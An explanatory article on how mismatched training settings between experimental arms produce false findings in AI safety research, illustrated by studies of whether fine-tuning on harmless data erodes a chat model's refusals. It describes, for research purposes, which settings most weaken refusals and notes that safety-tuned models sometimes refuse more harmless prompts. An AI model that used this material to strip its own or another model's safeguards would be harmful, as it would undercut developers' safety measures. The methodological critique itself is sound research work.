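# Hyperparameter Mismatches Between Experimental Arms and False Findings in AI Safety Research

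## How a difference in training settings becomes a false finding

Researchers who study the safety of language models often train one model with some treatment, such as a new safeguard or a suspicious dataset, then train or borrow another model without it and give both the same test. Each condition in such an experiment is called an arm, and the arm without the treatment is the baseline. If the treated model answers fewer harmful requests than the baseline, it is natural to conclude that the treatment made it safer.

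That reading is valid only if the two arms are alike in everything else that affects the result. A confound is a factor that differs between the arms along with the treatment and changes the result by itself. In a drug trial, it might be the patients' age. In language model training, it can be a hyperparameter, which is a setting that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn, such as the size of each training step. A hyperparameter mismatch is a difference between arms in these settings or in the effort that went into choosing them.

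Training settings alone can have a large effect on a model's safety. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model, on harmless instructions and answers. By changing only the training settings, they cut the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 15.96% to 4.62%. If someone had labelled those two runs "baseline" and "with safeguard", the safeguard would have seemed to cut unsafe answers by about 70%.

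### What the settings do to a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights. Fine-tuning, or further training, starts from weights that already hold a range of skills and usually a habit of refusing harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example answers. The training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability, and then the gradient of that loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the other way:

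θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights after t steps, g(θₜ) is the gradient at those weights, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. The distance between the weights and their starting point can't exceed the sum of the step lengths. The weights move further from that point when the steps are longer, when there are more of them, or when they keep pointing the same way.

The learning rate is the first setting to check. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that a model trained at a rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing, while a large rate can change the model enough to damage its earlier abilities. Between these extremes, a small sacrifice on the new task can preserve much more of the model's earlier performance. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, one run with a lower learning rate and smaller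 batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on a suite of older abilities.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared runs at the same training loss to test whether a high learning rate merely trains the model more. Although every model had fitted the new data equally well, the high-rate models did worse on general tasks, and their internal representations had turned further from those of the original. Measurements along single steps suggest that this happens because doubling the step roughly doubles the drift but less than doubles the fall in loss, so a high-rate run drifts more for the same progress. The four models tested had only about a billion parameters each, but the pattern held in all of them.

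A schedule changes the learning rate during training. The rate commonly rises from near zero to a peak, called warmup, and then decays, often along a cosine curve. Two runs with the same peak rate can therefore differ considerably. Summed over all steps, the learning rate under a cosine decay to zero is half that of a constant schedule with the same peak and length. For this reason, Rofin and colleagues held the rate constant after warmup in every run.

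The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. For a fixed amount of training data, it also determines the number of steps. Two epochs (passes through the data) on 16,000 examples take 2,000 steps with a batch size of 16 and 500 steps with a batch size of 64. Larger batches also make gradients less noisy. Gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, works much like a larger batch.

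Batch size and learning rate have to be considered together. Kim and colleagues suspect that small batches with a high learning rate pull a model out of its "safety basin", a region of weights in which it keeps its refusals. The gentle runs of Joshi and colleagues also used small batches, but with a low rate, because a model that takes small steps needs many of them to learn the task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in a theoretical account of forgetting. A lower rate reduces the change per step but increases the number of steps, so the guaranteed limit on forgetting may not improve.

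The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent applies the formula above directly. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Muon, a newer rule, works on whole weight matrices. The same learning rate, such as 0.0001, therefore has a different effect under each optimizer. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), Muon needed a higher learning rate than AdamW to move a model a comparable distance.

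LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes which numbers the training touches. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the original. The learning rate scales the steps of A and B, so the same learning rate does not necessarily move W′ as far as it would move W in full fine-tuning.

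The last of these settings belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. Left alone, such training can drift a long way in pursuit of reward. Researchers often hold it back with a KL penalty, so that training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training (the "policy"), π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the starting point, and β is the coefficient that sets the price of drift. The KL distance is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

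For example, suppose a model chooses between answer A, with reward 1, and answer B, with reward 0, and the reference model picks A 10% of the time. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/β), so it picks A 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2. If A is a bad behaviour that the reward function favours by mistake, a laboratory using β = 1 could describe the reward as nearly harmless, while another using β = 0.2 could describe the same reward as disastrous.

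KL distance also gives a rough way to compare arms, including arms that had no KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the distance from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for that fit. The relationship looks weaker elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models and datasets, which in a straight-line fit would account for only about 27% of the variation. Still, ordinary training choices produce widely varying distances. Most of the 48 fine-tuning set-ups in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) landed between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, a fifteenfold range.

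### A safeguard that does nothing

Suppose a laboratory invents a safeguard, some extra examples that it mixes into the fine-tuning data, and suppose the safeguard has no effect whatever. The laboratory measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged unsafe. Training at a high learning rate wears away the model's refusals and leaves an ASR of 20%. Training at a low rate leaves 6%. The full set of results, all invented, would be:

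| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 20% | 6% |
| With safeguard | 20% | 6% |

The safeguard makes no difference at either learning rate, but an experiment with two arms fills only two of the four cells. Researchers might take their baseline from an earlier paper that used the high rate, then train their own model at the low rate because training ran more smoothly there. They would compare 20% with 6% and report a gain of 14 points, all of which comes from the learning rate. If the rates had been swapped, they would have reported that the safeguard does harm.

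Testing on more requests does not help. With 500 harmful requests per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and the false gain is nearly seven standard errors from zero. The gap between the two models is real, but the researchers attribute it to the wrong cause. Repeating the training with new random seeds does not help either, as long as each arm keeps its own rate.

Now change one cell, so that the safeguard works at the high rate only:

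| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 20% | 6% |
| With safeguard | 8% | 6% |

The safeguard has an effect of 12 points at the high rate and no effect at the low rate, which statisticians call an interaction. There is therefore no single effect size, and the average of 6 points is wrong for both rates.

The crossed comparison still gives 14 points, but how they divide between the safeguard and the lower rate now depends on which change is made first. If the safeguard is added first, it accounts for 12 points and the lower rate for 2. If the rate is lowered first, it accounts for all 14. A developer who needs fast, aggressive training should therefore want the safeguard, while one who already trains gently gains nothing from it.

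LoRA-GA is a variant of LoRA that chooses its starting matrices from the gradient. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that, at a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of school mathematics problems, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.82. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about a hundred times larger, so it can learn at a rate that is too low for ordinary LoRA. Gains of this kind often disappear when the methods are compared over a full range of learning rates.

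The results in the low-rate column can also mislead. A model that training has barely changed will keep its refusals, but it will also have failed to learn its task, so an ASR of 6% is a good result only if the model can do what it was trained to do. Joshi and colleagues chose tasks on which their models could still improve, because otherwise a method could seem to preserve old abilities simply by learning little.

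### Luck from extra trials

Arms can also differ in how much the researchers tuned them. Tuning means training a model several times under different settings and keeping the best result. A team with a new method will naturally try many settings for it, but may run the baseline only a few times or once.

The size of the resulting bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Let each trial's score be an independent draw from the same normal distribution, for both arms, so that neither method is better. The expected best of k draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is

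E(k) = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. This is the formula in Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, for the special case of the largest draw. A table from the University of Washington gives the values: 1.16 for k = 5 and 1.87 for k = 20.

Suppose attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better, averages 15% in both arms, with a standard deviation of 3 points between trials. The expected best ASR is about 11.5% for the baseline, which gets 5 trials, and about 9.4% for the treated arm, which gets 20. The treatment therefore appears to lower ASR by about 2 points even though it does nothing. The first few additional trials lower the expected best ASR the most. If the baseline got only one trial, its expected ASR would be 15%, and the false gain would be 5.6 points.

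Whether those 2 points last depends on why the trials differed. If the cause was noise, such as the random seed or the particular test requests, they will mostly vanish when someone retests the chosen model on fresh requests. If the cause was the settings, the chosen model really is better and will stay better, but the improvement came from the search. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found this lasting kind of gain when trials differed in their hyperparameters, and criticized the fact that papers usually don't report the number of trials.

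Real scores do not follow a neat bell curve, and two methods can respond differently to the same amount of hyperparameter search. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) estimated the expected best score directly from the scores of 50 trials for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected best score with fewer than about 10 trials, but a neural network did better with more, so a claim about which is better is incomplete without the number of trials.

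### Why identical settings can be unfair

The obvious remedy is to use matched settings, which means giving every arm the same values. In the invented example, using the same learning rate in every arm removes the false 14-point difference. Matched settings work less well when the treatment changes how the model trains.

LoRA is the clearest case. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports learning rate sweeps for LoRA and full fine-tuning on 14 models. LoRA's best rate was consistently about ten times higher. Suppose a researcher wants to know which method better preserves a model's refusals, and trains both at the rate that suits full fine-tuning. The LoRA arm gets about a tenth of the rate it needs. It may well keep its refusals because it is undertrained, and the researcher may attribute the result to LoRA itself. If both were trained at LoRA's best rate, the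 full fine-tuning arm would be at a disadvantage instead. The mistake is common enough that Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns users against reusing their full fine-tuning rate for LoRA.

Methods differ in their best learning rate because the loss around their weights differs in shape. Where the loss is steeper and more sharply curved, training must take shorter steps to avoid overshooting. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest curvature. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured greater curvature in several LoRA variants that work best at low rates. The best rate for one of these variants was a tenth of the best rate for ordinary LoRA, so no single rate could have been best for both.

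The alternative is to give each arm the same tuning budget, measured in trials or compute, to find its own best settings. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sorts hyperparameters into three roles. A scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter has to be tuned separately for each value of the scientific one. The learning rate is nearly always a nuisance hyperparameter. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold at other values. No experiment can tune everything, so every real experiment has some fixed settings, and its conclusions need caveats about them.

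Equal tuning budgets do not ensure a fair comparison, because the arms may use different criteria to choose their best runs. Tuning only for performance on the new task tends to select higher learning rates, which is how Joshi and colleagues could make the same method appear either to forget or to retain what it had learned. If the baseline's team picks the run with the best task score and the safeguard's team picks the run with the lowest ASR, the comparison is biased even when both run the same number of trials. The data used to choose the run also matters. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning on the same data used for the final evaluation changed the ranking of 18 out of 40 models.

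The right kind of matching depends on the question. Researchers should match the settings if they want to know what happens when a developer changes the dataset but keeps the training recipe. If they want to know whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning, they should match the budget and the criterion. Matching the settings and then concluding that one method is safer can produce a false finding.

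### False alarms, false reassurance and the grades of verdict

In safety research, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. A false alarm overstates a danger. It would arise if a team trained on a suspicious dataset at the high rate and an ordinary one at the low rate, then attributed the extra 14 points of ASR to the data. A false reassurance overstates how well a safeguard works, as in the invented example above. It can also arise when defenders tune their safeguard carefully but test it against an attacker who tries only one learning rate, since the safeguard may survive only because the attack was poorly tuned. A false reassurance is usually worse because it can lead to the public release of an unsafe model, whereas a false alarm wastes effort and may discourage a harmless practice.

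Not every mismatch overturns a finding. Four grades of verdict cover the possibilities, here for a safeguard with a reported gain of 14 points:

| Verdict | What fairer runs show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses | The advantage changes sides | The safeguard raises ASR by 3 points |
| Shrinks | The advantage gets smaller, perhaps down to nothing | The gain is 4 points at every learning rate |
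| Holds only in a narrower range | The advantage is there under some settings and absent under others | The gain is 12 points at the high rate and zero at the low one |
| Merely suspect | Nobody has made the runs | The arms used different rates, and the other two cells are empty |

Research on training methods has examples of the first three. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found the reverse of the common belief that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. The belief holds if each method runs only at its best learning rate for learning, but when the learning rate could vary, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested ten rivals of AdamW with careful tuning for all, and their advertised speedups shrank, to 1.1 times at the largest model size. LoRA-GA's 11-point lead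 at a very low learning rate holds in a narrower range.

The last grade requires the most caution. Different learning rates in two arms make a confound possible, but the size of its effect is unknown until someone runs the missing combinations of safeguard and learning rate. The safeguard might have no effect, an effect of 14 points, or a larger one if the mismatch worked against it.

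## The claim that harmless fine-tuning data makes models unsafe

The Llama-2 runs in which new settings alone removed most of the unsafe answers responded to an older finding. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a chat model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. This is worrying because a company could weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for customers, and a filter that screens training data for harmful content would not catch this data.

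Researchers now often treat the finding as settled, and sometimes overstate it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues, along with three later papers, for the claim that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Qi and colleagues did train models on 100 examples, but those examples were openly harmful, and their harmless datasets each had at least 14,624 examples.

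### The original experiment

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. They trained both models on Alpaca, about 50,000 instructions with answers from an earlier OpenAI model, and on Dolly, 14,624 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. Before training, they removed examples with safety-related phrases from Alpaca and Dolly so that the data would not teach the models to refuse.

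For Llama, the researchers followed the official recipe, which was full fine-tuning for one epoch with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could choose only the number of epochs. The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

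| Model and training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The baseline here is the model before training, so there are no two trained arms whose settings could differ. The experiment shows what a dataset does under one recipe. It can't show how much of the damage comes from the data and how much from the recipe. That requires runs with the same data and other settings, and Qi and colleagues made some, for Llama on Alpaca:

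| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The harmfulness rate nearly triples from the mildest cell to the worst, even though the data is identical. Qi and colleagues pointed this out and warned against "reckless fine-tuning with improper hyperparameters". All eight cells are far above the 0.3% rate of the model before fine-tuning. But the grid has no learning rate below the official one, so we don't know whether a lower rate would have avoided the damage.

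The same paper also contains a small hyperparameter mismatch. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. They used the recommended settings for each method, so the batch size was 16 for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning. In the grid above, full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 has a harmfulness rate of 23.6%. At that matched batch size, the gap between the methods is 1.6 points rather than 9.1, or about five answers out of 330. Kim and colleagues later got the opposite ranking, with an ASR of 3.72% for LoRA and 15.96% for full fine-tuning.

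### A retest with gentler settings

Kim and colleagues challenged the belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety. Qi and colleagues had made only the weaker claim that harmless data can degrade it. Other researchers had since proposed remedies such as extra safety data and special training methods, and Kim and colleagues asked whether ordinary hyperparameter tuning would work instead. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches accumulated per update and the number of epochs. Their plain arm used a learning rate of 0.00002 and 8 examples on each of two processors, or 16 per update.

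The test was AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot". The plain arm gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of requests, and the best-tuned run to 4.62% (24 answers). Kim and colleagues also tried rehearsal, which mixes safety examples into the training data, and got 4.81% (25 answers). Tuning alone therefore did about as well as adding safety data. Kim and colleagues report no run that combines the two, so it is unknown whether rehearsal would still help at the gentler settings.

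The improvement was not peculiar to one model or dataset:

| Model and training data | ASR, plain settings | ASR, best-tuned run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3, Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% |

For Qwen and Phi it is hard to say how much damage remains, because the comparison has no scores for the untouched models.

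Kim and colleagues explain these results with the "safety basin", a region of weights that they suggest is narrower than the region in which the model stays useful. If so, a run of large steps could take the model out of the safety basin while it is still useful. To test this, they added random noise to the model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the refusals disappeared, while general usefulness declined only slowly. They also found that ASR tended to be higher in models whose weights had moved further from the original. Random noise only roughly imitates training, which moves weights in particular directions, but both results fit the idea that refusals are among the first things a model loses as its weights change.

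### Weaknesses of the retest

Kim and colleagues say their plain arm uses the same setting as the original study. The learning rate is the same, but the batch size is 16, while the original main runs used 128. One epoch on Alpaca therefore took about 3,100 updates, compared with about 390 in the original. In the original study's grid, reducing only the batch size, from 128 to 16, raised the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 23.6%.

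Qi and colleagues also ran their Alpaca-trained Llama on the 520 AdvBench requests with keyword scoring, and it gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of them. On the same dataset and test, the unsafe rate was 18.46% in the plain arm of the retest and 8.08% even in its best-tuned run. The retest therefore began from an unusually bad baseline, although the comparison doesn't prove that the original recipe was safer than the tuned one, because the keyword lists and prompts may have differed somewhat.

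The two figures of about 16% match by coincidence. The original 16.1% came from GPT-4 judging the responses of a model trained on Alpaca to 330 requests. The retest's 15.96% came from a keyword count on AdvBench for a model trained on Dolly. Kim and colleagues write that tuning brought the attack success rate to under 5% from an originally stated 16%, which reads like a correction of the earlier number. On the test both teams used, the original result was already about 5%.

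Kim and colleagues chose the best run by plotting ASR against usefulness, and they describe no separate set of harmful requests for making that choice, so some of the improvement may be luck. Seeds alone can make a large difference. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), three seeds of the same model and dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop in ASR, because the gentler settings did better in all three model families and the 2023 grid shows the same trend.

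A bigger problem is that ordinary developers don't choose settings this way. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a task usually checks how well the model does that task, and may never run a safety test. Kim and colleagues showed that safer settings exist, but a developer who wasn't looking for them might well pick others.

It is also unclear how much the gentler runs learned from Dolly. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that another model marks out of 10. The plain Dolly run scored 4.46 and the best-tuned run 4.89, so the safer settings don't seem to have made the model less useful. But training on Dolly probably made Llama worse at this test, since the untouched Llama-2-7B-Chat has an official score of 6.27, quoted by Qi and colleagues (a different model was the judge, so the scales may not match exactly). If so, a run that changed the model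 less would score higher whether or not it had learned anything from Dolly. A test of the task itself would have settled how much the runs learned. Kim and colleagues did see the danger of undertraining and gave the gentler runs more epochs, which matters because accumulating gradients over 20 batches cuts one epoch on Dolly from 900 updates to about 45.

The tuned models also became more reluctant in general. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that also contains disguised harmful requests, Llama's score fell from 80.48% with plain settings to 74.76% with tuned ones. Qwen's fell from 88.57% to 80.00% and Phi's from 82.86% to 77.62%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 210 prompts, which would mean that the three tuned models together handled 41 fewer harmless prompts out of 630, too many to attribute to chance. Tuning helped less on the disguised harmful requests,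 where Llama's ASR fell from 57.50% to 48.85%, than on AdvBench. So part of the improvement on AdvBench may come from models refusing more readily whatever the request, and AdvBench's plainly worded requests are the easiest kind to refuse.

Kim and colleagues also propose their own method, and their argument applies to the comparison they use to test it. The method keeps a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to where it started. On Dolly it reduced ASR to 2.70%, 13.3 points lower than plain fine-tuning. Both arms used a learning rate of 0.00002 and small batches, but Kim and colleagues tried several strengths of averaging and chose one that balanced ASR against usefulness, while the plain arm kept its default settings. A fairer comparison is with their best-tuned run. Against that run, the method lowers ASR by only 1.9 points, or ten answers, and has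 a lower MT-Bench score (4.33 against 4.89). It still has some advantages. It handled 80.00% of the harmless prompts, almost as many as plain fine-tuning, and had the lowest ASR of the Llama runs on the disguised harmful prompts.

### Damage at low learning rates

If poor settings were the whole explanation, gentle training should leave refusals intact. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, which are mild settings by most standards. The learning rate is especially mild for LoRA, which needs higher rates than full fine-tuning. The study trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and Dolly, with five seeds each, and tested them on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset.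 However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, while its links lead to versions without "Instruct" in the name. If those were the versions trained, the models may have had few refusals to lose.

That study mainly measured how much trivial changes affect the result. Fine-tuning Llama on Dolly for four epochs with identical settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed and, to some extent, on chance in generating the answers. That gap alone could make a useless safeguard look effective. Even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model gave different scores when the model sampled its answers at random, as most deployed chatbots do.

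Studies disagree about how the number of epochs affects safety. Qi and colleagues found that Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with more training. Kim and colleagues found that longer training at a low learning rate reduced the attack success rate from 15.56% to 8.56%. These results can all be correct, since the studies used different models, learning rates and batch sizes, but they don't show whether a second epoch is dangerous.

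Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, varied the learning rate directly, using data closer to what businesses use. They trained three chat models with LoRA on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation, at rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate damaged safety much more in all three models and on most of the tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy would tend to pick the more harmful rate and see no sign of the damage.

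Mistral-7B became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of task-specific fine-tuning, which found little danger to well-meaning users, may have underestimated the danger by testing safer models at conservative rates. This suspicion is reasonable, because 0.0002 is a normal rate for LoRA and 0.00002 is very low. But Mistral is a weak example of lost safety, because before any fine-tuning it already gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5.

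### What the data contribute

One of Kim and colleagues' own experiments suggests that data can matter as much as optimization, although they present their results as evidence that optimization matters more. When they trained Llama on Orca, another set of harmless instructions, the ASR was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% (one answer out of 520) with 50,000. In the same comparison, the ASR was 15.96% with Dolly and 18.46% with Alpaca. The gap between these harmless datasets is as large as the gap between the best and worst training settings.

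Fraser and colleagues ran the cleanest control for this. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, then trained Llama on them with the usual settings. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. Since the number of examples and the training recipe were unchanged, the difference must come from the answers. But a model has little to learn from its own answers, so its weights probably also change less. The experiment therefore supports both the data explanation and the drift explanation.

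Another control holds the answers fixed and changes the questions. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples barely changed a model's harm score (1.01 before, 1.00 after). The experimenters then rewrote the instructions in four versions, ranging from ones the original model rarely refused (6% of the time) to ones it usually refused (88%), and paired each with the same harmless answer. With the same training budget throughout, the final harm scores for the two extreme versions differed by 0.96, and the versions the original model refused more often did more damage. In effect, the training rewarded the model for answering where it would otherwise have refused. The claim about 100 harmless examples therefore holds for specially built examples, but it did not hold for the ordinary ones tested here.

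The effect seems to vary fairly consistently with the type of dataset. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports three LoRA runs on each of several datasets for seven chat models. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18, and the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for both. Task-specific datasets mostly changed compliance by no more than a few points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

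The effect Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca and Dolly still appears in newer models. The evidence on task data is less consistent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with LoRA, but another study with the same model, dataset and method found very little.

### Choosing settings by task accuracy

That other study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), mainly proposes that researchers choose the settings that best serve each fine-tuning run's purpose, as a developer would, and only then measure safety. This prevents them from choosing aggressive settings that make fine-tuning look dangerous, or weak ones that make it look harmless. It also applies the same criterion to every arm.

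To apply the rule, Vishnubhotla and colleagues needed tasks whose answers a program can check. They used GSM8K, two sets of science questions (ARC and Science10k) and a set of yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). They trained four Llama and Qwen models on each for up to five epochs, trying two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, and kept the most accurate version. Then they gave that version 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers.

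Harmfulness rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and fell in the other 5. Most of the changes were small. Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness rose from 5.11% to 6.93% after training on GSM8K, while its accuracy rose from 45.94% to 68.46%. Qwen-3-4B, which began with a harmfulness of 27.01%, became much safer on three of the four tasks. In many runs harmfulness peaked in the first or second epoch and then declined, so the most accurate version, usually the last, was often safer than an earlier one.

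The two largest rises were on ARC, where harmfulness seemed to climb to 48.74% for one Qwen model and 35.76% for the other. These rises were mostly measurement error. ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen models learned this so thoroughly that they often replied to harmful requests with a letter too. Llama Guard classified many of those replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Mismatched settings did not cause this false alarm, but they could easily cause one, since a harsher training run is more likely to reduce a model's replies to single letters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of answer coherence alongside every safety score. Excluding the two ARC results, the largest rise was just under 8 points and all the others were below 3.

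Other testing choices also changed the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B tested as safer than the original model on requests from SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests from another benchmark. When the smallest Llama was trained on Alpaca, the share of its answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell over five epochs, while the share of requests the model complied with rose.

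Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the rank, layers and epochs by accuracy, which is a better rule than choosing by ASR, but they did not search over the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher learning rate tends to bring both better accuracy and more damage, so a search that included it might well have selected less safe models.

### Safeguards against accidental damage

The choice of criterion matters just as much in judging a safeguard. SafeLoRA is meant to preserve refusals during fine-tuning that isn't intended to remove them. It uses the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its unaligned predecessor as a guide to where safety lies, and after LoRA training it adjusts any updates that stray too far from that guide. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA and a rival method, SaLoRA, were tested with different layers, ranks, learning rates,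 epochs, test requests and judges, so we can't tell from the published results which is better.

They compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA under two criteria. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K:

| Version | How chosen | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Highest accuracy | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA | Highest accuracy | 67.78% | 3.18% |
| SafeLoRA | Lowest harmfulness | 49.73% | 2.50% |

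When the researchers choose the LoRA and SafeLoRA versions by the same criterion, SafeLoRA more than halves the harmful answers and lowers accuracy by less than a point. If they had chosen LoRA's version for accuracy and SafeLoRA's for safety, they would have found a slightly larger safety gain and a loss of almost 19 points in accuracy. Readers could then have reached quite different conclusions about whether SafeLoRA is worth using.

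When accuracy was the selection criterion for both methods, SafeLoRA had lower harmfulness in 11 of the 16 combinations and higher harmfulness in 5, though two of the differences were negligible. On Science10k, it raised Qwen-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 5.71% to 9.74% and also lowered its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DataRx, selects the most useful examples from a safety dataset and mixes them into the training data. It lowered Llama 3's average ASR to 13.70%, from 20.24% with no safety examples, a drop of 6.5 points. Their headline result is a much larger drop, from 59.23%, because it compares DataRx with mixing in random examples from the same safety dataset, which raised the ASR. (With a better safety dataset, DataRx reached 4.31% and random examples 7.50%.) Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons at the higher learning rate, which they had found to be more damaging,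 so it is unclear whether DataRx helps at the lower rate.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim as Qi and colleagues made it holds in a narrower range. Training on general instructions such as Alpaca and Dolly weakens refusals under common settings, in many models and with several seeds. Gentler settings make the damage much smaller, though none of the studies shows that they eliminate it. For task-specific data, the effect is usually small and sometimes reversed, with exceptions that nobody can yet predict. The popular version, that almost any harmless fine-tuning makes a model unsafe, is false.

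The rebuttal is also weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues are right that settings have a large effect, but they measured it from a baseline more than three times as bad as the original on the same test, and their tuned models handled fewer harmless prompts. Telling developers that proper tuning largely solves the problem could falsely reassure them, because those who tune for accuracy may choose the higher learning rates that do the most harm.

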